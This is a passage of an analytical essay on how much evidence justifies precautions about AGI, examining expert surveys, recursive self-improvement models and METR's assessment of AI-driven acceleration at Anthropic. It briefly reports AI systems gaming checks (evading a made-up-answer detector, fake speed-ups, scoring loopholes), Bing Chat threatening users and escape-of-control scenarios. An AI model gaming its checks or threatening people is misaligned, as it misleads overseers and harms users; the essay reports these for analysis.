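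## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it

Companies and governments have to decide what to do about AGI before anyone knows whether it can be built. They need to judge both how likely AGI is and how likely it must be to justify a precaution. People often confuse the two judgments. Someone can insure her house against fire without believing that it will burn down, and a cheaper policy doesn't make a fire more likely.

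### The cost of each mistake

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an unstoppable chain reaction. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

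Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates it with experiments that test whether chemicals cause cancer in animals. If toxicologists treat a result as significant when chance alone would produce it 5% of the time, about 50 out of 1,000 harmless chemicals will look harmful (false positives). At 1% only about 10 will, but the toxicologists will miss more of the harmful ones (false negatives). To reduce both kinds of mistake, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals. James Chadwick took a similar approach in 1940, when he set out to measure the fission cross-section of uranium instead of debating how cautious to be with a guess.

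For a feasibility claim, a false positive means preparing for a machine that never arrives, which wastes money and may hold up useful work. A false negative means that the machine arrives and nobody is ready. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if somebody builds the machine, and let p be the probability that somebody does. Without the precaution the expected loss is 100 × p, so the precaution pays if

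100 × p > 1, or p > 1%.

A precaution is worth paying for when the probability that the system will exist is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If that ratio is below 3%, a person who thinks the system has a 3% chance of existing should pay, even though she is 97% sure the money will be wasted.

That makes precautions look easy to justify, but the example assumes that the machine is certain to cause the loss and that the precaution is certain to prevent it. If the machine would cause the loss only one time in ten, and the precaution would work only half the time, the threshold becomes

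1 / (100 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 20%.

The person who put the chance at 3% should now keep her money.

Higher stakes lower the probability at which a precaution is worthwhile, but they don't change the probability itself. If the possible loss in the first example were 1,000 units instead of 100, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, but the evidence that anyone can build the machine would be no stronger. Much of the writing about dangerous AI needs to meet only the lower threshold. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, advises readers to treat those arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof or very high probability. It notes that some theorists consider a catastrophe unlikely but still think people should study the risk and reduce it if they can. Someone can agree with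 them and still think that superintelligence will probably never exist.

High stakes can only partly make up for weak evidence. If the loss would be a trillion times the cost of a precaution, the precaution is justified when the probability of the loss is above one in a trillion, and nobody can tell whether an unbuilt machine is more or less likely than that. The same arithmetic would justify precautions against any other disaster that someone describes as large enough, including disasters that the first precaution might cause. Choosing among these precautions still requires evidence about which disasters are likely.

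Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. That is true, and a high-stakes estimate deserves more care than a trivial one, so an estimator can spend longer on it or report a range. But it doesn't follow that she should move the figure up or down because of the stakes.

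Douglas agrees that value judgements have no direct place in the argument for what is true. She thinks they matter indirectly, and at earlier stages than Rudner considered, such as when a scientist classifies doubtful data. Suppose a tester can't tell whether an AI system solved a problem or exploited a loophole in the scoring. Counting the attempt as a success risks a false alarm, and counting it as a failure risks missing a real ability. If the tester reports the total both ways, readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

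### Where the burden of proof falls

Courts set the burden of proof partly by how bad a mistake would be. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. When two companies dispute a debt, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so the judge only has to find one side's story more likely. Douglas, in a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, similarly advises scientists to consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly."

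How much evidence someone needs before believing a claim depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies this to the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls the claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it. So its advocates need to do more than show that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence doesn't exclude it, or that a few considerations favour it.

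To show how strong the claim is, Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Models of this shape have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued, but the population is now only a little over 8 billion.

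How much evidence a claim needs depends on how probable it was at the start. Suppose a claim starts at 1 in 1,000. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the probability to only about 1%. To reach 50%, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true. For a claim that started at 1 in 10, nine times as likely would be enough. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore agree about every piece of evidence for an intelligence explosion and still disagree about whether to expect one.

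Chiang asked only what would justify belief. Thorstad goes further and says it is appropriate to place low credence in the hypothesis until its advocates meet their burden. Low credence is disbelief rather than suspended judgement, so it needs its own support. Thorstad points to how unusual the supposed growth is and gives several reasons to expect it to slow. A weaker claim would need less evidence. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and a claim about a short burst of fast progress is less extraordinary than one about growth through many orders of magnitude. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to critics of the hypothesis, uses this point by distinguishing a weak version from a strong one and arguing that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. If so, people who worry about AI can drop the strong version, which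 is harder to defend.

### The "if" that disappears

In *If and Then* (2007), which is mostly about human enhancement, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complains about people who introduce a technology as a possibility and then treat it as settled. If we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He thinks people shorten this fair point to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, which skips the question of whether the research can succeed. The same thing happens when someone says, "If people build a superintelligence, it may escape their control, so controlling it is our most urgent problem." The conclusion may be right, but it needs another premise about how likely people are to build a superintelligence.

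Nordmann thinks this reverses the burden of proof. People who wanted action on global warming had to produce evidence that the warming was real, whereas people who doubt a speculative technology have to explain why they aren't preparing for it. One of his examples is from 2006, when Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, "seems at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite, and that it is therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring from a lack of certainty that both outcomes are equally probable. That would be a mistake, since someone who knows only that a lottery ticket might win has no reason to give it an even chance. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility is important to consider, which is reasonable even if its probability is well below one half.

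Another of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. In 2002 paralysed patients could use their brain signals to spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 the rate was 40 bits, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that if progress continued at that pace, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that nobody had shown a trend leading from spelling devices to anything like speech. The date was too early, but not absurdly so. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation. The implant detected her attempts to move her mouth rather than reading finished thoughts. Nordmann was right that the workshop had not justified its forecast, but a badly supported forecast can still turn out nearly right.

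He also says that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures when current developments need their attention. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and argued that effort should go where it does the most good. On her account, cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

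Roache is right that a scenario can deserve attention without being likely, as the threshold calculation shows. But the calculation requires a value for p, and a person who has forgotten the "if" has in effect set p at 100%. Weighing a precaution should also include counting what else the same people could have worked on, which is Nordmann's point about scarcity. Roache's reply gives no reason to think that any particular machine is feasible, nor did she intend it to.

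Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the burden on the other side deliberately. They ask anyone who dismisses the danger of AI to explain how humanity will survive, and list four possible stories:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- people ban the research;
- powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that do.

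Humanity is in danger only if all four stages fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the probability of danger would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. Getting it below 1% would take at least a 68% chance of success at every stage.

Only the story about scientific barriers concerns feasibility. Cappelen and his colleagues argue against it by pointing to the recent progress of AI and the talent and money going into the field. Someone who predicts that people will never build an extremely powerful AI must give a reason why progress will stop, but a person who says only that nobody has yet shown they can build it has made no prediction to defend. If neither side has good evidence, giving one of them the burden of proof decides which view is accepted by default without adding any evidence.

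### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments can't avoid having a default policy for when evidence is inconclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

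The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a disaster from AGI aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. They conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. Their doubt is reasonable, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. But a government that declines a precaution is acting as though the probability is too low to justify the precaution, even if no one has made an estimate.

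In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that demands too much evidence before it acts will find it harder to get any. Companies hold much of the relevant information and don't have to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some dangers are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine missions before it broke up in 1986. Nine successes in a row don't rule out a high risk of failure, because a craft with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete its first nine about once in 20 tries.

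Casper and colleagues also compare recent objections to AI regulation with arguments that defenders of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries once made. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it can't show that the evidence about AI is already sufficient. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody can do a similar study of superintelligences before any exist.

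The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence when policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". This fits the threshold calculation, in which a more burdensome precaution requires a higher probability to justify it. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that help people identify and study risks, and they propose 15 goals for such rules. A duty to report test results is a small burden compared with a ban, and it produces evidence that a government can use later to decide whether it needs the ban. The case for requiring reports is therefore strong even for people who doubt that AGI is close, provided that reporting isn't much more burdensome than it appears.

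### What a survey of experts measures

Someone who can't assess the evidence herself may ask experts, but their answers depend heavily on the question. Bales and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the group asked instead about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The answers were 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier since the group's 2022 survey, when it was 2060. Thorstad notes that answers to an earlier survey in the series were also moderately sensitive to wording.

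Many surveys leave little room for the answer "never". AI Impacts fitted each person's answers to a curve that always reaches 100% eventually. It also told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, so their dates don't allow for a war or a ban. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked by what year human-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, and let people answer "never". About one in six did. The published median left those people out, so only about 42% of all respondents, rather than half, expected the probability to reach 90% by that year.

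The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, handled the problem better by splitting the question. Its panel of experts first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050. Reporting only that experts expect AGI in 2050 drops an "if" of the kind Nordmann complained about. Combining the two medians gives a chance of roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The 20% chance left over from the first estimate covers arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival at all, so even here only a few experts need think AGI impossible.

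In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is consistent with the 80%, because the AAAI asked about one method, while the Forecasting Research Institute allowed any method until the end of the century. The AAAI result counts against claims that larger versions of today's systems will be enough. It is weaker evidence now because the respondents answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. It was also limited from the start, because most respondents worked in universities and they may have disagreed about what "current approaches" included.

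### The experts' record

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote, and people had been making such predictions for decades. That range is convenient for predictors because it is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that they may have retired by then. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

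The record of AGI predictions is bad, but it is also one-sided. As long as AGI doesn't exist, every predicted date that has passed was too early, and no prediction can be shown to be too late. A tally of expired predictions about flying machines would have looked equally bad in 1902.

Shorter-range forecasts can err in either direction, but recent ones have mostly been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other short-range questions, put it at 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest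 the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasters underestimated test scores a few years ahead, whereas the earlier predictors overestimated how soon high scores in one field would lead to general ability. A person could easily make both mistakes at once, so making every predicted date earlier would be too simple a correction. Weather forecasters learn how far to trust their predictions because they find out every day whether it rained, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about AGI.

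Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the same data, because their judgments are not independent. If a hundred researchers rely on METR's graph, a reader who has studied it already knows much of what they know. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts the debate about AI risk with his experience of learning relativity. As a teenager he thought it obviously wrong that clocks could run at different rates, but the evidence forced him to accept it. He sees few people changing their minds about anything important in the AI debate. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, so many people choose a side by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". He includes people who share his belief that humanity can build superintelligence and will probably do so within three decades.

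Companies that build AI raise money more easily if investors think AGI is near, and they face fewer rules if politicians think its dangers are remote, so their executives have reasons to exaggerate how near it is and to play down its dangers. Asking academics instead doesn't entirely solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that most computer-science faculty in its sample had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. They also point out that an article calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy originally left out the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Some researchers who warn about AI have interests too, because they depend on donors who share their fears.

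AI developers can be right even when a claim serves their interests, and they know things about their systems that outsiders don't. But their measurements deserve more weight than their predictions, and results they would have preferred not to report deserve even more. OpenAI, for example, admitted that its agents still fail at most of its longer research tasks. A company that wants people to believe in automated researchers gains little from that admission, although OpenAI also reported how much the agents had improved.

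## Applying the standards to AI that improves AI

AI companies report that their systems are helping to build better ones, and many people infer that AI can improve AI at an accelerating rate. This feasibility claim can mean at least three things.

- *Assistance:* AI systems make a leading company's AI research faster than it would be without them.
- *Autonomy:* AI systems can do that research as well as the company's own researchers and at no greater cost, without people choosing the problems or judging the results.
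- *Self-sustaining acceleration:* better AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no researchers and no chips.

The last two roughly follow definitions by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people use "recursive self-improvement" for all of these. In its loosest sense, the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as a blacksmith's hammer used to forge a better one.

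Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. AI systems could do all the research and still make slower progress each year because the remaining discoveries were harder. Progress could also accelerate with people still in charge, if the help they got from AI grew fast enough. The assistance claim is about the present, but the claims about autonomy and acceleration need a date. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a reasonable choice.

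### The feedback condition

Suppose that one round of research improves an AI system by 1 point on some scale, and that every later round yields r times the gain of the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1).

| r | Gain in the tenth round | Total after ten rounds | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.0 | Never passes 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 | Never passes 10 |
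| 1 | 1 | 10 | Steady progress |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 26 | Ever larger gains |

In *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang imagines someone with an IQ of 300 who can raise other people's IQs to 200 but no higher. Her pupils are less able than she is, so the next round does not raise the maximum and r is zero, the bottom of this scale. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires r to stay above 1 for many rounds, but his argument gave no reason to expect any particular value.

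The table also shows that AI could reach superintelligence without an explosion. At r = 0.9 the gains shrink toward zero, but their total approaches ten times the first gain. If the first gain was large, that might be enough to surpass human ability. Progress can also speed up at r = 1 if each round takes half as long as the one before, so gains per month are a better measure than gains per round.

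Real research has no neat rounds, and Cunningham and colleagues use a continuous version. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Raising A affects later research in two ways. It uses up some discoveries and prepares the ground for others, and it makes AI systems more capable, so that they help more. The total feedback is

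E = a + b × c.

Here a is the percentage change in the speed of research (how much researchers add to A in a month) when A rises by 1% and AI gives no extra help. A 1% rise in A makes AI systems b% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by c%. As A rises, its growth rate falls if E is below 1, stays the same if E is exactly 1, and increases if E is above 1.

For example, if a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, then E is 0.8. Better AI helps with research in this case, but growth still slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, E becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. The condition assumes a fixed supply of people and chips. Companies are adding both, so faster progress at a growing company doesn't show that E is above 1.

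In industries from farming to chipmaking, a is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software find the same, so the outcome depends on how much AI adds. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden considered a future in which AI does all the research, and estimated how many times software efficiency would double each time total research effort doubled. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1. Their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that soon slows and progress that accelerates sharply.

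Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback with the AI of 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies launched coding agents. Compounded over ten points, 15% gives a fourfold rise in productivity and 9% gives a 2.4-fold rise. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the actual figure has been rising lately.

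### Why the gains might shrink

David Thorstad, who thinks the intelligence explosion hypothesis deserves low credence, gives several reasons to expect r to fall. Ideas get harder to find. By one estimate he cites, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole would go only ten times faster, however much the AI improved at its share. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains. Chess programs' ratings, for example, rose by a similar number of points each time computing power grew by a given factor.

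The chess example is the least convincing of these, because the result depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Harder ideas do slow progress, but the size of the effect matters. An 18-fold increase over four decades is about 7% a year. Chipmakers met it by hiring and training people, which is slow. A company whose researchers are programs could add them much faster, as long as it had the chips to run them. Harder ideas lower a in the formula above, and they prevent acceleration only if b × c is too small to compensate.

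Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible ones: human judgement, if AI lacks the "taste" to pick good problems; chips for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers; and good data. A thousand brilliant researchers who share one laboratory will spend most of their time waiting to use it. But a list of possible bottlenecks doesn't show where progress would actually be held up, and a bottleneck that prevents a tenfold speed-up may still allow a twofold one.

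### Chiang's supporting arguments, five years later

Chiang backed up his comparison between Good and Anselm with arguments about how improvement works. Some have held up better than others.

He points out that nobody with an IQ of 160 has found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than going from 300 to 350. Schooling does raise scores, but only by one to five points for each extra year according to a 2018 meta-analysis, far less than the 30 points he asks for. The comparison is weak because nobody can redesign a person's brain, whereas developers can change a network's structure, size and training whenever they like. Researchers who are no cleverer than they were in 2021 have since built a succession of much more capable systems, so improving a machine has been far easier than improving a person. This is evidence of how much people can improve AI, but it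 doesn't establish how much AI can improve itself.

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a machine can run. Chiang describes a programmer who writes a new compiler that produces faster programs than her old one. She has to translate it with the old compiler, so the new one runs slowly at first. She then has the new compiler translate its own source code, which makes it run fast too. The compiler has improved itself, but repeating the step only produces an identical copy.

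The example shows that a program's ability to work on itself does not guarantee any particular value of r, which here is zero after a single gain. But the compiler stops improving because it never changes its source code, and AI systems now do change source code, including that of other AI systems. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reports an experiment by the start-up Weco in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose and test programs, had sped up one component of training for the same family of models by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. Both systems went further than Chiang's compiler, but AlphaEvolve also shows that the gain can be small even when a system improves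 the training of the models it uses.

Chiang argues that speed alone would not be enough. He imagines a program as able as an average human programmer, running for the equivalent of a century and writing a thousand lines of working code a day, a rate he calls prodigious. It would almost finish Windows XP, which has 45 million lines. In 2026, one engineer running about 50 agent workflows ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or about 49,000 a day. At that rate, 45 million lines would take two and a half years.

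So Chiang badly underestimated the quantity. But porting means translating a program that already works, and the original program already defines what the new version should do. His point was that building a more intelligent AI takes a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make, however long he had. Translating code, in any amount, doesn't show that a system can make such a breakthrough.

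Larger training runs turned out to be one of the "intelligence knobs" that Chiang doubted AI had. Better algorithms are another. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, people made most of these advances, with fast-growing budgets. Predicting text is also an imperfect guide to ability.

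Chiang also asked a harder question, how far anyone can optimise for generality. Compilers do best when they serve one narrow purpose, and he wanted arguments for an intelligence explosion that didn't rest on progress at specialised tasks. The model by Cunningham and colleagues allows for AI that gets rapidly better at optimising AI research but hardly any better at the rest of the economy's work. Language models have improved across many fields at once since 2021, which Chiang did not foresee, but the evidence of acceleration in 2026 comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

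Chiang's last argument is that breakthroughs come from many people building on one another's work. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, but other people made the later breakthroughs in DNA research. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so he suggests that a company might have to create several thousand artificial people to get one artificial physicist. It might need billions to match humanity's innovation.

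A developer who has trained one model that is good at physics can copy it, whereas the arithmetic assumes that artificial minds vary as people do and that the company has to find the rare talented ones. Copying doesn't add variety, though, since a thousand copies share the same blind spots. The AI systems doing research in 2026 also read what people publish and take direction from people, so they don't work in the isolation that Chiang imagined.

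That makes the present situation similar to a kind of recursive self-improvement that Chiang accepts. He thinks civilisations improve themselves when people invent tools, such as calculus, that help other people invent better ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is when AI helps a company improve AI. For now it is the company, including its staff. The autonomy claim, that the AI could do this alone, needs other evidence.

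### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

Companies' preferred evidence for assistance is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic put it at more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. This shows that its engineers rely on Claude, its AI model, but it is weak evidence that their work is faster overall, because a company could let AI write all its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

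Asking the staff is not much better. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from automated research were low, and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the result quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation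 was not the reason. Overall, it judged the pace to be about twice the old one, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also depends on models that outsiders can't use. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

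The share of the speed-up due to AI is even less certain. METR's tentative estimate is 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR says much of the evidence it saw but could not publish has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public position changed over the autumn. In August it had announced a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97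 from one of the private indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

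Everyone involved has something at stake. A company with a safety threshold at 2 has a reason to report slightly less than that, while one about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress sound fast. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was preparing a public offering and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also says Anthropic commissioned METR's report. Anthropic did invite METR in, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* states that METR takes no payment for its work. METR does depend on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

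Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons may be good, but readers still have to take the most important evidence on trust.

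The assistance claim, which is only that AI makes the research faster, is still credible because outside investigators with extensive access reached that conclusion after doubting the company's earlier evidence. But no one outside the company has enough evidence to be confident of the factor of two. A reader who takes the lower estimates seriously could reasonably conclude that the speedup at this one company is anywhere from slight to threefold.

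### Research without researchers

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for work that Claude carries out under human supervision, not for autonomous work. It used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

This share can't explain a doubling of pace. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of any doubling must come from help with the other 74%. This is consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

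In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. People still set the company's research priorities. The definition is clear, but it falls short of autonomy because a person still has to choose the problem and define it well, which may be the hardest parts of research.

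Kirgis and colleagues tested those parts in a study they released in July. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes the set-up. The experimenters took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

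The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up the machines, run hundreds of experiments and written up the results without help. But the agents didn't recognise when an approach had failed, and the reviewers found the experiments weak and the conclusions unsupported. Automatic reviewing tools had already identified many of the same faults, but the agents mostly failed to fix them and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. Both agents used less than half their budgets, and one declared itself finished seven hours early.

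Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, though well qualified, may have favoured their own approach to the question. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Both companies have since built stronger models, so the test doesn't prove what agents can't do in November. It is still useful because it showed that the agents failed in judgement rather than labour, and running them faster or running more copies would not obviously fix that.

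Small self-improving systems have a related problem, because their progress is limited by how their changes are checked. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 explains that these systems propose a change, run it, check the result, keep what works and start again. This cycle first worked in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the checking. In other fields, systems learn to pass the check instead of improving. One found ways around a detector for made-up answers, and Weco's system produced some speed-ups that were not real. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys this research and finds that, in limited settings, systems have become better at producing their own next improvements. The studies do not yet establish that this improvement accelerates reliably.

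In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, likewise reports that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. On the public evidence, then, the autonomy claim is false as of late 2026. An undisclosed system might be an exception, but METR looked inside one leading company and did not find one.

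The right response to the claim that it will be true by March 2028 is to suspend judgement. In September 2026 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends Anthropic's index and gets something near full automation by the end of 2027. A share that has gone from 1% to 26% in half a year could plausibly go much higher. But the work that Claude took over first was presumably the easiest to hand over, and the index doesn't measure how hard the rest is. People whose responsibilities depend on the answer should plan for both outcomes.

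### Whether the speed-up will speed itself up

To conclude that acceleration is self-sustaining, one would need to see each improvement in AI speed up research further. A single doubling of pace would not be enough, because if AI then gave no further help, progress would continue at the new pace or slow down as ideas got harder to find.

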